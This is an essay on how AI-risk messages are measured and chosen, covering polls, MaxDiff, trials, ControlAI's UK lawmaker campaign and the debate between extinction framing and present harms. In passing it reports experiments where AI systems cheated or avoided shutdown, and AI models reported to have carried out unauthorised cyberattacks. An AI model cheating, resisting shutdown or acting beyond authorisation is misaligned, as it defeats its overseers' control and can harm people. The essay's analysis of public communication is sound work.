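# AI risk messages with very wide appeal: the candidates, the dangers of promoting them, and how to check their accuracy

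## What wide appeal means and how it is measured

A wide-appeal message about AI risk is a statement of a sentence or two that most members of many different groups accept or find compelling. Candidates vary widely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is both the title of a book about AI and a slogan. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, including "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." One survey item in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a recommendation that mitigating existential risk from AI should be a global priority.

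A parent, a software engineer and a defence official could each understand any of these messages differently. Anyone choosing among them has to judge whether one sentence can suit such different audiences and still be true.

Three terms recur in the dispute. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans, and people who take it seriously mostly expect extinction to result from loss of control over a superintelligence. "Existential risk" is a little broader, since it usually also includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity. People disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to guard against catastrophe, but they cite surveys in which both experts and the public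 rate it unlikely. A claim that these outcomes will happen therefore needs more support than a claim that they could.

### Five things "it resonates" can mean

When a campaigner reports that a message resonates, the word can stand for any of five facts:

- agreement: people accept the statement;
- salience: people rank the issue high among those that matter to them;
- persuasion: the message changes a belief or attitude that people held before;
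- mobilisation: people act, for example by signing a petition, writing to a representative or changing their vote;
- correct understanding: people take from the message what its sender means and can defend.

People can be concerned about AI without ranking it as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues point to polls in which around 60% of people express concern about losing control of AI. Yet when the Seismic Foundation, Trippenbach's organisation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in 2025, respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Wide concern puts little pressure on a legislature when salience, the importance people give an issue relative to others, is low. "Salience" is also used to mean other things. Yanni, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum who listed what tests of AI safety messages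 ought to cover, used it for whether people remember a message and know who sent it, and used "persuasion" for whether the message gets them to act.

Agreement and persuasion are even easier to confuse. The Harvard survey covered 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but 93% had agreed beforehand. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe did rise, from 50% to 70%. Among attendees with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, whereas 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. So the event probably persuaded newcomers, but they had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group that missed the talk.

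There is another drop from persuasion to action. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2024), an analysis of vaccination campaigns, uses a conversion rate of 0.6, meaning that six of every ten people who newly report being in favour of a vaccine get it. It also cites other research that puts such rates between 0.33 and 0.55. These rates can't be assumed to hold for letters about AI, but some discount surely applies there too.

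Correct understanding gets the least attention of the five, perhaps because a misunderstood message can still score well on the other four. In *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, Bhui and Gershman studied an old Avis slogan, which said that the car rental firm was number two and therefore tried harder. A listener can take that as a promise of effort or as an admission of being second best. The slogan's effect changed when the experimenters changed what participants believed about the market. Listeners also draw conclusions that a message does not state, here called implied claims. For example, one listener may take "Keep AI under human control" to mean a ban on superintelligence, while another may picture a manager signing off on software decisions.

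One simple check is to have people restate a message in their own words, as students did in *The Development of an Instagram Reel-Based Bystander Intervention Message Among College Students*. This shows whether they missed the main point, but not whether people who repeat the same sentence disagree about what it requires. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure that disagreement. A varied set of raters looks at a rule alongside concrete cases and answers two questions about each case, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. For example, the rule might be that students cannot use AI for their homework, and the case a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course. Each rater's two answers are combined into a verdict between 0 and 1. If x is the average verdict across raters, the disagreement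 on that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone firmly agrees and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. A nine-to-one split gives 0.36. The ambiguity of the rule is the average disagreement over all the cases. A campaigner could test "human control" the same way with a dozen cases, though raters who agree may all have misunderstood it.

### Appeal across groups

Measuring any of the five facts gives a score for each group, and there are three common ways to turn those scores into one judgement. The weighted average multiplies each group's score by its share of the population and adds up the results. The lowest-group score is the score in the least receptive group. The spread is how much the groups' scores differ, most simply the highest score minus the lowest.

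Take an invented case with three groups of equal size, where each score is the percentage of the group that agrees.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 | 60 |
| Group 2 | 75 | 58 |
| Group 3 | 30 | 55 |
| Weighted average | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| Lowest group | 30 | 55 |
| Spread | 50 | 5 |

A's average score is four points higher than B's, but B's lowest-group score is 25 points higher than A's, and B has by far the smaller spread. Which message ranks higher depends only on the choice of measure. A does not meet the definition of wide appeal at the start of this section, since seven in ten members of group 3 do not accept it.

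The average also depends on how much weight each group gets. If group 3 makes up more than about 43% of the population and the other two split the rest equally, B has the higher average too. An organisation that needs a bare majority in a referendum has good reason to look at the average. One that needs a law to survive a change of government should probably care more about the lowest score, because a message that 70% of one party's voters reject gives that party something to campaign against.

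A small spread between groups' scores doesn't by itself show that a message has wide appeal, since an unpopular message that scores 20 in every group has no spread. A large spread is more useful, as a warning that groups respond differently. In work on COVID-19 messages, *Endorsements vs. information* reports that an endorsement by President Trump polarised people's responses, while expert guidance and nonpartisan information rarely did. An average over both parties would hide that split.

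Researchers on public deliberation have already used the lowest-group score on AI questions. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, had members of the US public draft guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. They looked for statements with the highest possible agreement in the group that agreed least. The finished guidelines had 75–81% support overall, and the lowest support in any group by age, gender, religion, race, education or party was 70–75%. A message with wide appeal should show a similarly small gap between overall support and support in the least supportive group. However, these participants had learned about the issue and deliberated on it first, unlike people who hear a slogan.

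The lowest-group score becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), a later study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that a statement can bridge the division that matters and still be excluded because of one low, possibly mistaken, prediction for a subgroup. Small subgroups make this worse. A random sample of 80 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, so with a dozen subgroups the lowest score is low partly by chance. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues kept the lowest-group rule but added statements selected by the Community Notes algorithm, which looks for support that does not depend on which side a voter is usually on. A simpler precaution is to choose a few important groups before seeing any results.

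Some researchers multiply the groups' scores instead, so a low score in one group pulls the result down but doesn't decide it alone. In the invented example, A then gets 0.180 and B gets 0.191, which is nearly a tie.

More ambiguous statements did not reliably get higher lowest-group scores when Dong and colleagues studied four online discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Each discussion had two opposed camps, and a statement's score was the lower of the two camps' agreement rates. One might expect vagueness to help, since everyone can read their own view into a vague message, and Dong and colleagues expected something similar. If it did, a message might suit many audiences only by saying very little. In a separate set of British group discussions, "strongly agree" became rarer and lukewarm answers more common as ambiguity rose, while the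 share who disagreed barely changed, so vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

I would treat this finding cautiously, as the researchers do. They used language models instead of people to rate ambiguity, and on the one topic where they checked, the models' scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with human ratings. None of the discussions was about AI risk. Still, the finding removes one reason to think that a popular sentence must lack substance.

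### What four kinds of test can show

An agreement poll measures the share of people in each group who accept a statement, and these shares can be used directly in all three measures above. It cannot measure whether the statement changed anyone's mind, and a single agreement question cannot measure how high people rank the issue. People who rate many messages on a scale also tend to rate most of them high, which makes it hard to choose between the messages.

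Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, avoids the problem of generous ratings by making respondents choose between messages. They see a small set of messages, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with other sets. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, each person answered 15 questions with four messages each, so each of the 18 messages appeared about three times per person. A score near zero means people picked a message as most compelling about as often as they picked it as least compelling.

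This separates messages well, but it scores each message only relative to the others on the list. If none of the 18 appealed to people, one would still rank first, and a message could rank first in every group without a majority in any of them accepting it. Trippenbach and colleagues present their exercise as finding what would make people most likely to act, but they also describe the task as choosing the most compelling message. Neither measures how many people actually acted, for example by signing a petition.

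In a dial test, participants in a focus group turn a dial to show their reaction while they hear a message. The results can show at which phrase the audience becomes more or less favourable, which a single rating at the end would miss. But these reactions may not reflect the message's effects. The National Communication Association explains in an article that people may rate a message favourably because they already believe it, in which case the rating reflects their existing views.

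Health researchers have studied this gap for years by comparing perceived effectiveness (how persuasive the audience thinks a message is) with actual effectiveness (what it does to attitudes, intentions or behaviour). *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* (Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues, 2023) summarises two reviews with conflicting results. One found a correlation of 0.41 between the two measures. The other found that they matched only 58% of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance. In the paper's own study of Australian drinkers, ratings of whether a message motivated people to drink less predicted what they reported doing three weeks later, but ratings of whether it was easy to understand did not. Audience reactions are therefore some evidence of a message's effect, especially when people are asked about its effect on themselves.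 They are weak grounds for choosing between two messages with similar scores, whether those scores come from MaxDiff or dials.

A randomised trial assigns people to messages by chance, usually with a control group that sees none, and then compares their attitudes, beliefs or intentions. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, the experimenter can attribute a difference in outcome to the message. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes such an experiment on AI. Participants answered questions, read a packet of articles that either did or did not describe AI systems in human terms, and answered again. Another group read articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether one reading session could detectably shift opinion.

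American campaigns run trials of this sort on a large scale. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 of them, with 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. Professional experience does not seem to be a substitute for such trials, since political professionals guessed the effects of 172 campaign messages no better than laypeople did (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

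Trials are limited by their size and their setting. Tappin and Hewitt's best guesses are that a typical vaccination message shifts attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations and that messages differ from one another by about 0.04. If 900 respondents are split evenly between two messages, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.07, so the worse message will often come out ahead. They estimate that even this small pretest raises a typical campaign's impact by about 4%, because picking the better message slightly more often than not is worth the modest cost. The setting matters because respondents are paid to read to the end, unlike people scrolling on a phone. Tappin and Hewitt put the correlation between a message's effect in a survey and its effect in a real campaign at 0.5, but they found little evidence, and anything from 0.2 to 0.8 is plausible.

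A false message can score highly on all four methods. Trials and polls can include questions about what people took the message to mean, but checking whether that meaning is accurate requires evidence about AI.

### Four positions

Some campaigners want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others, including Trippenbach and colleagues, would start with harms that people already face or expect soon, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and build towards rules that also guard against catastrophe. A third group would demand that humans stay in control of AI rather than warn of a danger. Still others doubt that anyone should promote short messages at all and would rather explain the whole argument.

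## Saying plainly that AI could kill everyone

Most people who want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone believe it and think others need to know. They also have a practical reason, which is that the measures they want, such as an international ban on building superintelligence, would require large sacrifices from governments. Concern about lost jobs or harmful chatbots would not justify those sacrifices. ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for such a ban, relies heavily on this argument. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) argues that countries without real conviction about the danger will neither make the sacrifices nor stay vigilant when political circumstances change. A government that had heard only about chatbots might pass a law on chatbots and do nothing more.

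### What the two best-known messages claim

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies, like nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she tells the politicians she meets about these signatories.

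The sentence only sets a priority. It contains no probability, date, policy or account of how AI would kill anyone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sign. That probably helped the list of signatories grow so broad, but a signature is therefore poor evidence of how likely the signatory thinks extinction is.

The comparison with nuclear war is also about priority, not the size of the danger, since two problems can both deserve urgent work without being equally dangerous. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* omits that distinction and credits the experts with a warning of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war".

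"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is a conditional forecast of what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, not a prediction that someone will. Yudkowsky and Soares attach no probability to the forecast, but "everyone dies" sounds certain. People who haven't read the book also have to guess what "it" is, and some may think of the chatbot on their phone. When Soares later discussed his worry with readers, he stressed that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, but the title leaves out that condition.

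So a person can accept the 2023 statement and reject the book's title. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the statement. He could not honestly repeat the title because, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

### Soares's case for courage

Soares argued for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote while the book was on pre-order. He addressed people who already believe the danger is grave, especially those who work in policy, and accused many of them of hiding that belief.

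Soares argues that listeners take cues from the speaker. Visible embarrassment about bringing up extinction teaches them that the subject is embarrassing, while they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He adds that speakers have little reason for embarrassment, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field have all raised the same concern. By courage he means what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash.

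Many advocates who fear superintelligence talk instead about milder dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect a better reception. Soares thinks that listeners notice the mismatch and become suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. As he describes it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He argues that politicians will look for another motive if they can't see why backers who believed that everyone might die asked for so little. Soares quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that it would entrench the big technology firms. Soares concludes that both men saw an ordinary dispute about regulating a new industry.

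The example is weaker than the general point. Cruz and Vance could have said the same about a bill that mentioned extinction in its first line. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill concluded the opposite, that a slightly more diluted version might have become law. Soares admits that the episode could not settle their disagreement.

Finally, Soares suspects that speakers mistake their own discomfort at saying something far from the social consensus for evidence that the audience would react badly. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that he feared superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and that he thought the process could start in as little as three years.

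One dinner is weak evidence, and the MIRI post relies mainly on the praise the book received before publication. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. This is striking because they had no obvious reason to flatter the authors, but they were responding to a book-length argument, not to its title, and there were only about seven of them. Other groups responded less favourably. Few celebrities answered cold emails, and most AI workers and elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not endorse it in public, so the book had won their agreement, in the terms used earlier, without mobilising them.

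### Objections and replies

Readers disputed much of this in the discussion. One agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but pointed out that a person can state a more modest view with equal confidence, for example that existential risk is real and society should do more about it. Soares accepts that people should state only what they believe, but he objects to cautious vocabulary. He argues that "risk" describes remote possibilities, and that a passenger in a car speeding towards a cliff should shout "stop", not propose a talk about gravity risks. The 2023 statement is rather timidly worded by that standard.

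Another reader gave a reason for his impatience. People constantly hear, often from cranks and salesmen, that they should pay attention to something unlikely because the stakes are enormous, and they have learned to ignore this argument. Soares replied that hardly anyone who has studied the matter thinks the danger is small. A critic answered that a well-known sceptic had put it at around 1%.

A critic working from a chance of disaster near 25% raised a more difficult objection. He said he could not honestly announce "this is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what he wanted from the people doing the stopping, since a coalition to halt AI could make many outcomes much worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists who insisted that the Shah's regime had to end and were in some sense right, but had not considered how differently its end could turn out. Someone replied that many people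 with such doubts do wish AI development would stop, yet outsiders hear them recommending that it continue. The critic admitted that he had sometimes made this mistake and said he now tries to say openly that he wishes it would stop.

This exchange shows that "say what you believe" and "say that everyone will die" are different pieces of advice. Yudkowsky and Soares can follow both, because they believe that everyone will die. A campaigner who puts the chance at one in four, but borrows their title because it is memorable, is choosing words for their effect. Soares criticises people who talk about bioweapons for doing the same thing.

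One critic also argued that a stronger version of SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and that it is hard to see who would have switched to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill surely would not have. Soares answered that he had recommended a different bill, openly aimed at preventing extinction, and not the same bill with harsher wording. He recalled predicting that it would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that hindsight might be affecting his memory. If he is right, bluntness can lose votes now for the sake of a later benefit, which is an awkward trade for anyone who also thinks the danger could begin within three years.

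Finally, the critics questioned what had caused the warmer reception. One argued that politicians had become more willing to discuss extinction almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that the openness of congressional staff had surprised him as early as the summer of 2023. He also gave some credit to experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided shutdown. A reader who had worked on a policy report remembered fierce resistance in 2023 to printing the word "extinction" and thought it had gone by 2025, which fits either explanation. Later events have made it even harder to separate the effect of frank speech from the effect of the technology. By December 2026, AP was connecting public concern with AI models that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

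### ControlAI and common knowledge

ControlAI also argues that bluntness helps make the risk of extinction common knowledge, an argument that would hold even if bluntness changed nobody's mind. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Andrea describes the aim as making sure that "people know that other people know" about the risk.

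Suppose forty MPs privately fear that AI could kill everyone, but each stays silent because she thinks she is alone and expects ridicule. If all forty signed a public statement of that fear, they would learn nothing new about AI, but they would no longer have a reason to stay silent. The members of Congress who praised the book only in private may be in this position. Signatures under a call for "safe AI" would not help them, because they would still have to guess which signatories feared extinction. This argument favours explicit language, as long as the signatories themselves use it.

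The statement that British lawmakers sign is less explicit about extinction than ControlAI's briefings. In the UK version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority. The signatories' own claims are that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that the UK should introduce the binding regulation it has promised. A lawmaker who worried about cyberattacks but found extinction far-fetched could honestly sign it.

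Some supporters go further. Des Browne, a former defence secretary on ControlAI's list, warns of a technology that "could extinguish humanity" (Browne, 2026). His essay creates more of the common knowledge that ControlAI wants than a signature alone does.

### What ControlAI has achieved

ControlAI's figures are easy to mix up because some cover the UK and others cover several countries. García Martínez counted the briefings she took part in as a ControlAI policy adviser. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* gives totals for December 2024 to January 2026. An assessment of the British campaign, which lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives figures up to 5 May 2026.

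| Up to | Result | Who counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 briefed, 1 in 3 signed | UK only: MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures, in roughly equal shares | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | Over 200 briefed | Parliamentarians in several countries | ControlAI |
| January 2026 | Over 110 supporters | UK lawmakers only | ControlAI |
| March 2026 | 279 briefed | Lawmakers in several countries, plus staff in over 90 US congressional offices | Andrea |
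| 5 May 2026 | 125 signatories | UK only: 93 at Westminster, 32 in the devolved legislatures | lgonza |

ControlAI claims that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. Dividing the 110 supporters by the 200 people briefed gives 55%, but this is the wrong way to check the claim because the 200 probably include around 50 Canadians and Germans. ControlAI puts the number of British lawmakers it has briefed at just over 150.

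The more exact rate, about 48.5%, comes from lgonza and covers only politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign. It leaves out those who signed by email without a meeting and those who signed in person before the meeting started. It also leaves out the large majority of lawmakers, who never agreed to meet. The 125 signatories are about 8.9% of all British parliamentarians, and they include roughly 46 of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons.

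A rough calculation shows how much the exclusions matter. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. If every one had been with a different politician who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures, leaving nearly 50 people who signed some other way. The assessment attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. The remaining signatures are not evidence that briefings persuade people, since many of those lawmakers may have agreed already, but they support the argument from common knowledge as much as any others, because signing made a private opinion public.

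The assessment also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for how fast it recruited supporters. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in sixteen months with about three staff working on Parliament. ControlAI started with no contacts and an issue that few politicians had heard of. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, recruited MPs clearly faster, signing up 87 in about a year, though it had a sympathetic press and an issue that voters already cared about.

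The assessors disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, that they took much of their data from ControlAI, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. A bigger limitation for choosing a message is that none of the eight comparators was an AI campaign that used milder words. The comparison can therefore show that ControlAI recruits quickly, but not that talk of extinction is the reason. Persistence might explain it instead. García Martínez wrote repeatedly to lawmakers who had not answered, and says that nobody was angry with her.

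### The campaign in late 2026

In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs who support ControlAI proposed amending a cybersecurity bill so that the government could order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, as lgonza reports. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers. The government declined to back it. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills from individual members very rarely become law.

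These lawmakers wanted a ban and an international agreement, which went beyond the regulation sought by the 93 at Westminster who had signed the campaign statement by May. The two lists may not contain the same people, so the figures don't show how many supporters were willing to go that far, but more than 70 names is a substantial number for such a demand. In November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports the campaign, was due to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

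In the parts of Sobel's speech that Out-Law quotes, he spoke of human control, sovereignty and national security, and called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", but did not say that it would kill everyone. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that at the end of November Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Downing Street attributes Burnham's alarm to talks with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies.

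Two explanations fit this pattern. Blunt briefings may have convinced some politicians, who then chose words they were comfortable using in public. Or the politicians may have judged that voters would respond badly to talk of extinction. Soares would say they were projecting their own discomfort onto voters, but politicians have some experience of what their voters will tolerate.

### From lawmakers to the public

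ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers don't show how voters would respond to one plain sentence, because the meetings last about 45 minutes, usually with two members of staff who can answer questions. García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to make the case alone. She starts instead with the 2023 statement and lets the politician read the signatories' names. By her account, the plain sentence works poorly without the names and the explanation.

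García Martínez also describes misunderstandings that only a conversation, not a poster, can clear up. One politician's staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. She suggests asking people who assume this whether boards always function perfectly to prevent harm.

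The lawmakers who accept a meeting are also unusual, because they chose to spend most of an hour on AI, much as the audience at the Harvard event chose to attend a talk about the book. And ControlAI did not randomly assign some lawmakers to hear about jobs or child safety instead, so nobody knows how many would have signed a similar statement after a gentler briefing.

The campaign's evidence about the general public is thin. In a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, 79% of respondents in the UK supported a national AI regulator, and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. People can support both measures for reasons unrelated to extinction. ControlAI also reports that it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials, but the number of people who acted is much smaller. An earlier total of 160,000 messages came from a little over 30,000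 people, or about five messages each. Those people had also come to a campaign site of their own accord. Survey tests on broader samples are a better guide to voters, and in those tests extinction messages tend to mobilise people least.

None of this rules out ControlAI's own method. The UK has only about 1,400 parliamentarians, so a few persistent advisers could eventually offer each of them a meeting.

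## Starting from jobs, children and other harms people already see

The practical case for leading with present harms is that a campaign aimed at millions of voters can't offer each of them a 45-minute meeting, so it has to work with what they already care about. Many people who make this case also fear catastrophe, but they think extinction is a poor opening subject and that voters angry about threats to jobs or children can win rules that experts alone cannot.

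Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few voters care about an issue, elites and institutions decide it, and that in the United States this currently favours the technology industry. They therefore consider public pressure necessary, though not sufficient.

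### Three barriers to talk of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues blame three features of human psychology for the failure of extinction messages to mobilise people.

One argument for starting from harms people already see is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they play down or reject the message. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then catch people's attention but lose it. The research cited for this covers subjects such as conversations with advanced cancer patients and how reminders of death affect brands, and none of it concerns AI.

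This barrier also fits badly with the paper's own examples. The AI stories that drew the most public interest were about suicides, which are reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They attribute its effect to the fact that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, people can respond to a message about mass death when it connects with something they know.

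The next barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. Experiments since the 1970s have found this even among highly educated people who know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to AI systems that help to build better AI systems. Someone who expects steady progress will find a scenario of rapid acceleration unrealistic and see no urgency. These experiments were not about AI either. The bias also affects when people think a danger might arrive more than whether they think it exists, and people can understand "AI could kill everyone" without understanding exponential growth. British lawmakers presumably share the bias, yet more than a hundred signed ControlAI's statement.

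Finally, most people have no personal experience to which they can relate an AI takeover, whereas a parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves, which they call the self-reference effect. The cited studies tested memory, so applying the effect to political action on AI is an inference. This barrier is still the most plausible of the three, because it can explain the interest in both the suicides and the film.

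Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their closest evidence is Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement and the British government's AI safety summit later that year. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of deaths in Belgium, Florida and California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, also rose after the Californian case in August 2025. A spike after a shocking news story isn't evidence of lasting concern. Their MaxDiff survey ranked jobs and children highest and extinction lowest, but it can't show which barrier, if any, produced that ranking.

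Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend using a bias, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. A vivid story about a chatbot and a suicide can therefore make such deaths seem more common than they are. They recognise this and still consider the stories useful, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice without giving figures gains support from a mistake she could have corrected.

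### Four messages and the people they could bring together

| Message | Groups it could join | What they might demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI threatens jobs | Unions, office workers, students | Limits on AI in contracts, tracking of job losses |
| AI companions endanger children | Parents, grandparents, child-safety groups, politicians in both US parties | Age limits, safety duties for chatbots |
| Data centres raise bills and spoil neighbourhoods | Farmers, homeowners, environmentalists | Local bans, a moratorium, protection from higher bills |
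| Unaccountable billionaires are deciding everyone's future | All of the above, plus others who distrust big technology companies | Limits on corporate power |

Many people worry about what AI will do to jobs but have no obvious demand to make. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 57% expressed concern about AI's effect on employment, and people in focus groups talked about respect and being replaceable as well as pay. But participants often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Unions have won limits on AI in particular contracts, such as those of Hollywood writers and actors. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, the journalist Brian Merchant doubts that even the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, could clearly state their preferred AI policy.

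Parents have more direct experience. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, a release from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 81% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the past six months. In Seismic's survey, 69% of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Yet only 9% of the young users in Ofcom's survey had used a chatbot for company, and 85% of their parents valued how chatbots help children learn. A parent who supports banning AI companions for children may not want to slow AI down.

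Local opposition to data centres has produced the largest crowds. Hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, where about three usually attend. An organiser described goths with nose rings beside grandmothers with walkers. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents such protests as the diverse, nonpartisan working-class coalition that many on the left have always wanted. Understanding AI cites a count by Heatmap, a climate news site, of more than 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. The most common complaint is about water use, which is often greatly exaggerated.

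Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the message about billionaires ties the others together. He calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms", and says the disease is a set of unaccountable investors and executives who are gathering enormous power. This message is closer to loss of control than the others are, since both concern who can stop a company from building something dangerous. But it blames ownership, and a government laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence as easily as a billionaire's company could. The summary of FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives communicators nearly opposite advice, to move away from stories centred on corporate interests and inevitable harms.

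These groups may not want to unite. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a London protest in February 2026 that Pause AI had organised with a left-leaning group. He disliked most of the speeches and felt he was supporting a generic campaign against big technology companies. Merchant told Understanding AI that Senator Bernie Sanders's remarks about existential risk alienated some people on the labour left. They disagree partly about facts. Safety advocates worry because they think AI is advancing fast, while some on the left think companies are exaggerating its progress.

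### The bridging argument

How would anger about a chatbot or an electricity bill make a catastrophe less likely? The argument of Trippenbach and colleagues has three premises:

1. Messages about present harms raise the salience of AI more than extinction messages do.
2. When enough voters care about AI, politicians face a demand for rules that outweighs the industry's opposition.
3. The rules passed in response also reduce catastrophic risk.

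The searches and the message test give the first premise some support, but whether it holds depends on which issue gets people's attention. Someone angry about a data centre may end up caring more about electricity prices and no more about AI. Andy Masley, who writes against exaggerated claims about data centres and is also worried about advanced AI, points to a Heatmap poll that let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. Very few gave a reason resembling a concern about AI safety.

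Trippenbach and colleagues support the second premise with research on campaigns over civil rights, climate and guns that pushed their issues onto the political agenda. They expect separate worries about AI to combine, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security combined into "the environment", though they offer this as a guide to thinking, not a prediction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives a reason to doubt this. The climate movement's many factions all want to slow and reverse global heating, but striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence share no such goal.

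The third premise matters most to people who worry mainly about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later apply all of these to greater dangers.

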